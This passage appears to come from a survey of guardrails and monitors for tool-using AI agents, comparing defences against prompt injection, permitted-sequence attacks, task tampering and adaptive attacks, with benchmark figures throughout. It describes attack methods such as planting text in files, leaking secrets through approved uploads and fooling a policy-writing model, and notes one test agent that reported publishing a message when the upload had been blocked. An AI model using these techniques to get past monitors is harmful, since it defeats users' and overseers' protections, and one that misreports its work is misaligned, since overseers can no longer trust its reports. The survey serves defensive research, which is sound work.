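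The repair described earlier requires the value to appear in the answer to a lookup that the agent issued. With this change, the planted lines no longer altered any verdicts, and the rules caught as many of the original attacks as before with no additional false alarms. Trusting only tool results, a restriction the workspace rule already had, does not solve the problem because a planted email also reaches the agent through a tool result.

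On the original traces, the two versions of each rule had the same detection rate and the same rate of firing on benign runs, so an evaluation would reveal the weakness only if it included attacks on the monitor itself. Researchers tested the repair only against these few kinds of planted line, which they added to recordings without rerunning the agent.

### Rules written for the test

The five general rules did poorly on R-Judge because many of its unsafe records involve privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice. The harm in those records is in the text, which the rules do not check.

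Xiao and colleagues achieved an F1 score of 91.8% on the same collection with deterministic rules that can also match patterns in text. The five general rules score about 34%, calculated from their counts. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records flagged.

Xiao and colleagues used a language model to help write their rules from R-Judge's own list of risks, and people reviewed the rules. The score shows that rules can work well when the people writing them know which dangers to expect, but not how the same rules would perform on records with different risks. R-Judge is also a fairly narrow test. According to *AgentDoG* (2026), it covers 114 tools, and its records average 5.28 turns.

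In *AgentDoG*, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 also reached an F1 of 91.8% on R-Judge without a separate set of rules for each risk, but it made different errors.

| Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules by Xiao and colleagues | 97.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.1% | 97.0% |

The rules raised fewer false alarms, while GPT-5.2 missed fewer unsafe records. *AgentTrust* (2026) suggests that model judges handle unfamiliar cases better than rules do. On a separate, held-out test set, handwritten rules were right only 48% of the time. A general model judge was right 84–85% of the time and wrongly blocked almost nothing.

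### Structure and content in tool-call traffic

Developers can train a detector on labelled runs instead of writing rules. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors that used the structure of a run with detectors that used its content. The first kind received the name of each tool, the length of its response and a number computed from its arguments. The second kind received numerical representations of the meaning of the arguments and responses. Three of the eight detector designs also used links between calls that followed one another or shared data.

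The main data came from RAS-Eval, a collection of runs that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It includes 605 harmless runs and 3,797 attacked ones. Zavrak measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked run a higher risk score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

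How the data were split had a large effect. A random split can put runs of the same task in both the training data and the test data, while a split by task tests the detector only on tasks absent from the training data.

| What the detector reads | Random split | Split by task |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A structural detector tested on a random split scores slightly higher than a content detector tested on new tasks. But much of the structural detector's success comes from recognising tasks by the tools they use, which doesn't help with tasks it has never seen. Content detectors lose much less accuracy on new tasks.

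The links between calls added little. On new tasks, a simple neural network that ignored them scored 0.896, and the best network that used them scored 0.917. Decision trees that used only the content scored highest, at 0.975.

These results partly reflect the kinds of attacks in RAS-Eval. Most replace arguments or falsify responses without changing which tools the agent calls, so a structural detector has little to detect. It might catch attacks that add an unusual call more easily. All the attacked runs also came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless ones came from eight. A content detector may therefore have learned to recognise that model's style, as Zavrak acknowledges.

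Content was much less useful when the attacker changed only the arguments. In one test, the detector caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 36.8% of the 57 that changed arguments alone. Replacing a supplier's account number with a thief's would be harder to detect in this way, because the call still looks like an ordinary payment.

Detectors also did worse on ATBench, a more varied collection, where the best reached 0.784. Zavrak describes ATBench as real-world data, but *AgentDoG* explains that software generated the runs in a 500-run version of it. The software first picked a risk and an outcome for each run. A planner then built a task around these, and other components simulated the user, the agent and the tools. Results on such runs may not carry over to agents in real use.

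Zavrak's detector gives its verdict only after a run has ended. It can help an investigator find attacks, but it can't block a payment.

### Learning an agent's usual behaviour

Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a guardrail that learns from past runs and checks each consequential call before it takes effect. For every argument, it records whether the value came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted one. It then applies up to three checks:

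1. A classifier compares the call's position, the earlier calls and the origins of its arguments with patterns from past runs. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. For ambiguous calls, a list of values from past harmless runs is consulted. Agent-Sentry allows the call if its sensitive values are on the list and come from trusted sources.
3. A language model judges the remaining calls. It reads the user's request, the proposed call and short excerpts from any untrusted content that supplied a value.

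Sequeira and Iqbal built two versions of the classifier, one using decision trees and the other using combinations of eleven handwritten tests, such as whether a tool has supplied this kind of argument before. Both learn from known attacks as well as harmless runs. Both also rely on the agent to report where each value came from, even though a planted instruction may have misled the agent. Agent-Sentry compares some of these reports with the actual text, which reduces the risk of relying on a wrong report but does not remove it.

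Sequeira and Iqbal expect unfamiliar behaviour to show up as ambiguous and reach the judge, but neither classifier guarantees this. The decision trees assign every call a probability of attack, which may be close to 0 or 1 even for a call unlike anything in their training data. The other classifier allows by default any call that matches no known combination of test results.

The Agent-Sentry paper tested its system by replaying 5,380 of its own recorded runs, in which users usually named at least one sensitive detail, such as the payee. With decision trees, the system allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks, and only 3.1% of its decisions needed the judge. On the original tasks from AgentDojo and the more open-ended AgentDyn benchmark, the same trained system still blocked 90.9% of the attacks but allowed only 64.4% of the harmless runs.

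One reason is that the original requests often leave the agent to get the payee or the amount from a file, so harmless values come from untrusted sources, just as an attacker's would. Sequeira and Iqbal consider such requests unrealistic, but Ma and colleagues concluded that typical use leans towards less precise requests. If Ma and colleagues are right, the lower figure is the better estimate of how many harmless runs Agent-Sentry would allow in practice.

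The judge alone achieved most of the full system's performance. With a carefully written prompt, it allowed 98.0% of the harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of the attacks. But it added an average of 2.4 seconds per run, compared with 0.07 seconds for the full system. It also did worse with a plainer prompt, allowing 82.0% of the harmless runs and blocking 75.5% of the attacks. The earlier checks therefore save time and make the system less dependent on a good prompt.

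The next table compares Agent-Sentry with Progent and CaMeL on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks.

| Guardrail | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, decision trees, new runs | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, handwritten tests, new runs | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, handwritten tests, runs it had learned from | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Progent | 93.7% | 88.4% |
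| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% |

Sequeira and Iqbal emphasise the third row, in which Agent-Sentry beats Progent on both measures. They argue that this comparison is fair because the people who write Progent's policies also see the whole benchmark. But a policy that a person writes from a list of tools is different from one fitted to the runs used in the test. On new runs, Agent-Sentry blocks more attacks than Progent but also more harmless work.

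On Sequeira and Iqbal's own runs, Progent blocked 97.7% of the attacks but allowed only 69.2% of the harmless runs. They gave it one fixed policy per agent, which could not allow an email address in a task where it was a legitimate recipient and block it in another where it was the attacker's target. They did not test Progent's ability to write a new policy for each request in this comparison.

The comparison with CaMeL is less even. Because CaMeL replaces the agent's normal loop, it can't check recorded calls, so Sequeira and Iqbal ran it live with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. CaMeL's score in the middle column is the share of tasks it completed. Agent-Sentry's score is the share of harmless runs it did not block, and the collection includes only runs in which an agent had already completed the task. Only CaMeL therefore lost points when the model failed at a task. Still, CaMeL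 completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, so its fixed plans do seem to be a serious limitation there.

Agent-Sentry's results on new runs also have a version of the problem that Zavrak found with random splits. Sequeira and Iqbal kept different wordings of the same user task together when they divided their own runs into training and test data. But they had paired the two benchmarks' 63 attacker goals with many user tasks, so the same goals appear in both sets. Agent-Sentry blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks across the different ways the planted text delivered those goals. Sequeira and Iqbal did not test it on attacker goals absent from the training data.

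## Experiments in which every step is permitted

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces the permitted-sequence attack, which reaches a harmful result using only actions the rules allow. In its example, a user asks an agent to compress a patent application into an archive to save space, then to delete the original because the archive has the same content, and later to delete all archives to free up more space. Each request looks ordinary, but the last one destroys the only remaining copy.

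A sequence rule could catch this attack by keeping a list of copies.

| Call | Known copies afterwards |
|---|---|
| Compress the document | Original and archive |
| Delete the original | Archive |
| Delete all archives | None, so the rule blocks the call |

If the rule protected the last copy of every file, it would block nearly every deletion, because most files have only one copy. It could instead protect only files that the agent has copied or compressed during the run, but it would still block some legitimate work, such as when a user asks the agent to compress a folder, upload the archive and delete both local versions. The rule would also miss the attack if the agent had made the archive in an earlier run that the monitor has no record of.

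Having the guardrail ask the user instead of blocking would not stop the attacks in STAC, because the attacker is the user, or someone who has taken over the user's account, and would say yes. For the same reason, an intent check that only compares the action with the request would allow the harmful action. Approval from a second person, or a way to undo deletions, would offer more protection.

### How often the attacks in STAC succeed

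Li and colleagues used software to generate STAC's 483 attacks, each of which consists of two to six tool calls. The agent received an invented conversation containing the harmless early steps instead of carrying them out itself. A language model playing the attacker then had up to three messages to get the agent to make the final call. Across eight agents, the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. The rate was above 90% for every agent except the one based on Magistral Small, which sometimes lacked the ability to complete the attack.

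The average does not measure how much the sequence contributes. In 390 of the cases, the attacks succeeded 95.1% of the time with the invented conversation and 72.8% of the time with a single request for the final step. Agents therefore often took the harmful step without any lead-up, and a rule on that one call might have stopped them. This fits the replay of STAC, in which rules that made almost no use of order flagged 71.8% of the chains.

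The attacker also had advantages that a real one might lack, such as knowing the environment's data in advance. When the attacker saw only descriptions of the tools, and the agent used real file and browser tools, 35.5% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 helped generate the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded. All eight agents used models from 2025 or earlier.

The defences Li and colleagues tested were instructions in the agent's own prompt, not separate guardrails. The table shows attack success rates for the agent based on GPT-4.1.

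| Added instructions | First message | Second message | Third message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Summarise the user's intent so far | 79.3% | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% |
| Lessons from earlier attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms and benefits cut the attacker's success rate by 28.8 percentage points on the first message, but only 6.7 points by the third message, after the attacker had adapted to the agent's replies. ToolShield remained more effective, but it had learned from attacks in the same environments. In all these tests, the model the attacker was trying to persuade also had to decide whether to refuse. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a separate judge would do if it read only the user's messages and the calls.

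### A harmful plan made of acceptable parts

In STAC, the attacker leads the agent from one step to the next, but a single request can have the same effect if the system splits the work into steps itself. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, describes a company system in which one model plans the work and other agents carry out the subtasks. A user asks for a live feed of customer account data to a cloud dashboard so board members can view it on personal devices. The plan extracts the records, reformats them and publishes them. Each subtask is routine, but together they send personal data outside the company without the agreement that company policy requires.

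Ten of 14 such requests led to plans that violated policy, even though two content filters had passed every subtask. Ahad and colleagues conclude that even a better filter could not catch these plans by checking subtasks one at a time. But their proof assumes that every subtask is safe by itself, and their own data cast doubt on that assumption. In 12 of the 14 scenarios, a language model that scored each subtask separately against a policy rubric rated at least one of them 4 out of 5 for violating policy. These scores were not reliable, though, because the model also flagged compliant versions of five of the requests.

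Checking the whole plan worked better. A second language model flagged all ten successful attacks and none of eight harmless plans, but this result is partly circular, because a plan counted as a successful attack only if that model judged it unsafe. Fixed rules on data flow provide more independent evidence. These rules flag combinations such as retrieving records in bulk and sending the result to an outside address. They flagged nine of the ten attacks and none of the harmless plans. But Ahad and colleagues had written the harmless requests to stay clearly within policy, for example by using totals or internal channels, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would block an outside publication that the company had approved.

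### A permitted upload that carries a secret

The rules on copies and data flow rely on records of what has already happened in the run or what the plan will do next. These records are not enough when the harm lies in the content of a permitted call. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, studied a coding agent that has to upload reports to an approved service. A sandbox blocks the agent's network access, so a program outside the sandbox sends approved requests on its behalf. Planted text contains an instruction to include a secret from a configuration file. The guardrail checks only the destination, so the request goes out with the secret in it.

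The table gives the results for 30 tasks, each run twice in every set-up. Harm means that a secret left the system or a protected file changed.

| Set-up | Attacked runs with harm | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guardrail on calls | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox without network access | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guardrail and sandbox, with approved requests sent from outside | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
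| The same, plus a check for lines copied from secret files | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the harm but also blocked every harmless upload. Sending approved requests from outside the sandbox restored the uploads but allowed the leak again. The line check then refused any request that contained a complete line from a secret file. Both remaining leaks came from one task, in which the agent sent the secret value without the label in front of it, so no complete line matched. In a smaller test, encoding the secret also got it past this check.

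Singh and Srinivasa tried two stricter rules. One blocked all web requests and shell commands once the agent had read a file containing secrets, much like Schneider's "no Send after FileRead". This stopped the encoded leaks but also blocked every harmless upload the agent attempted after such a read.

The other rule allowed only a fixed public message. It blocked two attacks, but also two harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a notation the rule didn't accept. The agent nevertheless reported each time that it had published the message. After Singh and Srinivasa changed the rule to accept both notations, the harmless uploads succeeded and the attacks still failed. Code can therefore check content precisely if a developer can list the acceptable messages, which isn't possible for a freely written report.

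These experiments used one locally run model and a few handwritten attacks that did not adapt. In the smaller test, the software that measured harm missed three encoded leaks at first, so leaks might have occurred even where it counted none.

### Changing how the agent does the user's task

A harmful value can also look like a normal part of the task. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues call such attacks task tampering and built a benchmark of them in *Beyond Instruction Override* (November 2026). In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a false claim that supports a refund of $1,074.99. The agent needs the refund tool either way, so the attack changes only the refund amount.

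Zhang and colleagues count planted text as an injection, however it is worded, if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. For example, a buyer can say why they want a refund but can't decide how much the platform pays. The benchmark has 90 cases, in which agents do office work, maintain a software project or settle marketplace disputes. Some of the planted texts contain orders, while others state a false rule, fact or consequence. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in an average of 17.0% of runs across five models.

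Zhang and colleagues tested Progent and DRIFT. Progent's rules limit which tools an agent can call and with what arguments. DRIFT uses the user's request to plan a sequence of tools and make a checklist for their arguments, then checks each call against both. It also has an isolator, a language model that removes text from tool results if it conflicts with the request. The next table counts the calls in which an agent tried to do what the attacker wanted.

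| System | Agent's model | Attacked calls | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | GLM-5 | 26 | 0 |
| DRIFT | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 | 3 (9.7%) |
| Progent | GLM-5 | 64 | 5 (7.8%) |
| Progent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 3 (5.8%) |

Checks on the choice of tool blocked none of these calls, because the user's own task needs the same tools. All 11 blocks came from checks on arguments. These checks missed most of the calls because the policy usually can't specify the right value before the agent looks it up, as with the payee in the banking runs. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm is in free text, such as the body of an email, which these policies generally don't restrict.

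Removing the planted text before the agent read it was more effective.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| DRIFT's isolator alone | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT with all its checks | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

The isolator works best on text that resembles an instruction. With GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78–85% of the planted texts that specified an outcome for the agent to pursue. It completely removed only 26–34% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a figure, because these read like ordinary evidence.

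Progent's small benefit came entirely from the office tasks, where it reduced attack success from 14.8% to 6.4% but also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 92.1% to 43.6%. In the other two environments, attacks succeeded slightly more often with Progent than without. CaMeL required values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. Almost no attacks succeeded under this rule, but agents also failed most of the harmless tasks.

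A narrower rule could stop the inflated refund by comparing the amount with the order record. Like the payee rule, it has to keep the result of an earlier lookup, and it would also block a larger refund that the platform meant to give as goodwill.

Another case in the benchmark has no number to compare. A buyer has measured the faults of a used camera, and the seller argues in planted text that the measurements don't count as evidence. The attack succeeds if the agent denies the refund. Denial is a normal outcome of a dispute, so a rule on permitted values would allow it. To catch the error, a guardrail would have to read the evidence and the platform's policy and judge the seller's argument.

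Naming each environment's authoritative sources in the prompt also helped. Attack success fell to 8.9%, and agents completed 99.3% of the harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues caution that the prompt contains the principles they used to build the cases, so it might work less well elsewhere.

### Asking whether any permitted sequence does harm

Stateful rules can prevent some of these attacks without a person writing a rule for each one. In *Sapien*, from October 2026, a language model writes a policy for each request before the agent reads any outside data. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A plain allowlist, which names only the permitted tools, has to allow transfers of any amount to anyone. Sapien's policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, then allow a transfer only to a sender and for an amount found in last week's transactions.

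The usual live test plants text and counts how often the agent obeys it, so a model that ignores the text makes a weak policy look strong. Replaying fixed attacks removes the model's resistance but covers only the recorded sequences. Sapien's test assumes that the attacker already controls the agent and asks whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. In Wagner and Soto's terms, it asks whether A(u), the set of sequences allowed for the request u, overlaps with M, the set that achieves the goal:

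1. If the policy completely forbids a tool that the goal requires, the attack fails.
2. If the policy allows the attack recorded in the benchmark, the attack succeeds.
3. In other cases, a language model that knows the policy and the goal searches for an allowed sequence that works.
4. People decide any cases that remain.

The test also assumes that the attacker can fool any language model that evaluates a condition in the policy. The table shows the share of attacks for which the policy left no route to the goal.

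| Benchmark | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because most of the attacks there need a tool that the user's task does not. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the task's own tools are enough for the attack in only 17% of cases. Toolathlon has longer tasks and over 600 tools, and Sapien's developers wrote attacker goals that target the tools and data each task uses. On Toolathlon, the stateful policies blocked about twice as many attacks as the allowlist, but still left a permitted route for more than a third of the attacks.

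These percentages describe the policies, not how often attacks would succeed in practice, since a real agent might refuse to cooperate. They are also less certain than a proof, because a failed search doesn't show that no harmful sequence exists, as Wagner and Soto's first search for a mimicry attack demonstrated. Some of the results therefore depend on the judgement of the people who decided the remaining cases.

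The stateful policies slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed and added delay. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because writing the policy took time.

Of the Toolathlon attacks that Sapien allowed, 16% succeeded because the policy was looser than it needed to be. Often the policy specified the folder the agent could write to but not the exact file. Tighter rules could stop these attacks. The other 84% depended on meaning, usually in text the agent produced. For example, one attacker goal is to have a summary of interview feedback describe a rejected job candidate as a strong hire. The user asked for that summary, so the call is legitimate and only the text is wrong.

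### When the user leaves the decision to a document

The attacks differ in what a guardrail would have to know to stop them.

| Attack | Missing information | Where a guardrail could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the last archive | State | A record of copies and deletions |
| Publishing customer data in three steps | State | The whole plan and a record of approvals |
| Inflating a refund | State | The order record |
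| Sending a secret to an approved service | Content | The body of the request |
| Denying a valid refund | Content | The evidence and the platform's policy |
| Paying as a hostile file instructs | The user's purpose | The user |

Both successful attacks in Garby and colleagues' 1,296 banking runs were of the last kind. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Most runs were easier to defend, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. In the other 47, the actions in the plan could be enough to carry out the attack. These 47 combinations produced 423 runs, including the two successes.

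The agent could make the payment because Garby and colleagues let it mark untrusted data as acceptable when a task required this. Without that permission, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer complete three of the 16 user tasks, which depend on a file's contents. The same attack succeeded in tests by CaMeL's developers, who placed it outside the threats they aimed to stop. Garby and colleagues consider such cases the limit of what information-flow control can do.

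Another failure occurred when a user made an even broader request, telling the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. CaMeL, running without its policy checks, wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, and the attack succeeded in two runs. Fixing the plan before reading the file gave no protection because the plan itself was to follow the file's instructions.

*Sapien* handles such requests by leaving a gap in the policy. After the agent fetches the document the user named, a model writes the missing part of the policy from the document's contents. This is stricter than permitting every action after the fetch, but whoever controls the document can still decide what the policy permits. Sapien's test therefore counts an attack as successful if it depends on a gap the attacker can fill.

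More state or a closer reading of the file is unlikely to settle these cases, because the user did not say in the request whom they expected to pay or how much. A guardrail can show the user the payee and the amount before the agent sends the money. If that would interrupt the user too often, a developer can limit the amount the agent may send without asking.

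## Tests against attackers who adapt to the guardrail

Tests with a fixed set of attacks can make a guardrail look more protective than it is, because a guardrail that stops a known attack may still let through a revised version, as pH did in the system-call tests.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why fixed collections of attacks overstate protection. The collections are small, and developers often design or train their defences on similar attacks, so a defence can score well by fitting the examples. Defences that stopped nearly all the attacks in public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new ones.

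### What an adaptive test requires

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, while an iterative-adaptive attacker queries the system repeatedly and revises the attack after each result. A test can include either kind of adaptation alone, but a demanding test includes both.

The attacker also needs feedback, and how much they get depends on their access. An attacker with the least access sees only what the system does in the end. One with more access also sees numerical scores, such as a filter's confidence that a text was hostile, and can tell from them whether a revision came closer to succeeding. An attacker with full access also sees the model's internal workings.

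An attacker's chance of success can rise sharply with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) under an automated adaptive attack on coding agents. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

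| Attempts | Measured attack success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The measured rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. It still rises from about one in twenty to nearly two in three, so an attack success rate means little unless researchers state how many attempts they allowed. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence should not count as secure if a day of computing on ordinary hardware can break it.

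An agent that stops whenever a document looks suspicious can reach an attack success rate of zero and still be useless, so He and colleagues also require tests to report benign utility and utility under attack.

Many successful attacks can still be a poor test if they all work the same way. He et al. compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two automated methods that train a model to write attacks. Against a small agent model, PISmith succeeded 68.8% of the time and RL-Hammer 33.4%. The researchers then trained one agent to resist each method's attacks and tested both agents with new ones. Under the strongest new attack, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks failed 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's. Both methods tended to reuse the same few strategies in different words, so extra successful attacks added little to the agents' training.

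### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning (which trains a model by rewarding successful attacks) and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. In the new tests, it was above 90% for most of the twelve.

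| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Added instructions or markers keep the model on its task | Above 95% |
| Training (3) | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate model flags hostile text | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Secret knowledge (2) | A hidden test reveals whether a text has changed the model's behaviour | 95% for one; the other bypassed in every case |

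One of the trained models allowed only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden test, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew its design succeeded 95%.

On a selected set of scenarios, automated search found successful attacks in 69%, while the human participants collectively found them in all. An automated test that fails to break a guardrail is therefore weak evidence that nobody can break it.

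These results provide little direct evidence about structural rules, because none of the twelve defences was a fixed policy on an agent's actions. MELON came closest, since it compares tool calls, but both sets of calls come from a model that has read the attacker's text. The study also did not test an intent check like auto mode's, which reads no tool results. Some of the defences were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers and did not involve agents.

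Training may also work better than the table suggests if the training attacks are varied. He and colleagues rewarded their attack-writing model for finding new strategies, then trained agents on the results. Iterative-adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0% to 10% of the time across three models. All the attackers were automated, so the agents were not tested against human attackers, who did best in the contest.

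### Adaptive attacks on Progent

Narisetty and colleagues tested a structural defence, Progent, in June 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's policies. They took eight user tasks from each of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace settings, paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting, and ran the whole test three times.

The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the policies. It used planted text that presented the harmful action as a routine part of the task, in an attempt to get the model to permit it.

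| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Attack success, average** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |
| User tasks completed, banking | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| User tasks completed, Slack | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
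| User tasks completed, workspace | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| **User tasks completed, average** | **45.2%** | **27.1%** | **25.8%** |

Progent cut average attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. But the adaptive attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect its softer wording made the agent less likely to obey. They did not run the adaptive attack against an undefended agent, so the test can't separate the guardrail's effect from the agent's own resistance.

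The attack was also adaptive in only one of the two senses. It used knowledge of Progent's design, but it was a single handwritten template that the researchers did not revise when it failed. They did not try an attack that stays within the tools and arguments the policy allows.

In the workspace setting, Progent halved the number of tasks the agent completed, although no attack succeeded there even without a defence. Runs with Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls, because a model writes the policy and may revise it after each tool call. A better model would probably write policies that block less of the agent's work. Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, used GPT-4o and report that Progent maintained the agent's utility while reducing attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

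Shi and colleagues had also run three adaptive attacks. Two used handwritten text that asked the policy writer for broader permissions, and the third used AgentVigil, an automated method that searches for effective attacks. They approved every requested expansion automatically, as in their main experiments. Attack success rose only slightly, staying between about 0.5% and 4.2% according to Narisetty and colleagues.

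These tests target the model that writes the rules. An agent can avoid this risk by keeping its initial policy, which the model writes before the agent reads any outside data. With a fixed policy, 2.5% of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% when Progent could update its policy. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion of it, none succeeded.

### Where fixed rules give way

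A rule that no attacker can change may still miss some forms of a harmful call. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested this with real guardrail code and a simulated agent. The attacker could make up to 25 attempts, vary the arguments of each call and remember which variants the guardrail had blocked. The last column covers an agent that the attacker controls completely.

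| Guardrail | One disguised attack | Up to 25 adaptive attempts | Agent under full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked tool results and a model that detects attacks | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 53% | 85% | 92% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 15% | 85% | 92% |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 15% | 31% | 62% |
| Permissions tied to the user's task | 4% | 8% | 23% |

The simple and hardened checks look equally good against a single attack, and their results differ only when the attacker varies the arguments, for example by writing the same file path or recipient in another form. A fixed attack set that contains only the forms the developer thought of can therefore overstate the protection from structural rules too.

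The strictest guardrail also blocked confidential data from leaving. The attacks that got past it were minor on the researchers' scale, such as saving a false report or adding a harmful link to an email the agent was allowed to send. The simulation had only 13 kinds of task, so 8% corresponds to one kind.

The 100% in the first row is less informative because the simulation assumes that detectors and prompts weaken with each attempt. Aljumaily and colleagues also tested two small real models, using only fixed attacks, and the larger model's results contradicted that assumption. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs, and the strictest guardrail let through 1.3% and 7.7%.

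A guardrail can also fail because its policy is wrong, even if it enforces that policy perfectly. *Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) tests a guardrail for diffusion language models, which draft a whole reply and refine it over several passes. At each pass, the system limits tool names and sensitive arguments to values that the policy permits. No static or adaptive attack succeeded when the researchers supplied a correct policy for each task. When a language model chose the policy from the user's instructions, protection depended on whether it chose well. In both cases, the agent could still choose among permitted actions, so an attacker could try to influence that choice.

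### False claims that make a harmful action look right

An attacker who can't change the rules can still give the agent false information. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The platform rates one restaurant 4.5 and another 3.9. The owner of the second can edit its descriptive tags and uses them to claim a platform rating of 4.9. The agent accepts the claim and orders from the second restaurant.

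A check on the action approves the order because the restaurant appears to be the highest-rated one, which is what the user asked for. An intent check that reads no tool results would not receive the false rating, but it also couldn't identify which restaurant the user's request refers to.

PIPES checks each tool result before the agent reads it. For structured data, it has a description of who controls each field and what kind of information belongs there. A language model looks for text that goes beyond the field's purpose or contradicts a more trusted source. For instance, a restaurant's tags may describe its food but may not set its rating. For emails and web pages, the model uses the agent's earlier actions to work out what content to expect. If the agent opened the inbox to find a code from GitHub, an email from someone else about another matter doesn't fit. In the tests, PIPES removed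 any item that failed the check.

Kariyappa and colleagues gave their automated attacker ten attempts per case. After each failure, the attacker saw the agent's reasoning, as well as the defence's reasoning and verdict. The table gives averages for an agent based on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on 135 attacks in VitaBench (deliveries, shops and travel) and 60 in AgentDyn.

| Defence | Attack success, VitaBench | Attack success, AgentDyn | Score on harmless tasks, both |
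|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 80.0% | 90.6% |
| Model that checks each action | 38.6% | 3.3% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor, which removes planted instructions | 19.1% | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| DRIFT, which checks both results and actions | 17.9% | 5.0% | 83.1% |
| PIPES | 2.8% | 1.7% | 92.5% |

Across all six groups of tasks, attack success fell from 84.7% to 21.0% with the action check and to 2.3% with PIPES. The action check did well on AgentDyn but missed more than a third of the VitaBench attacks. A likely reason is that many VitaBench attacks replace what the user wanted with something similar, such as an order from a different shop, so the action itself looks less suspicious.

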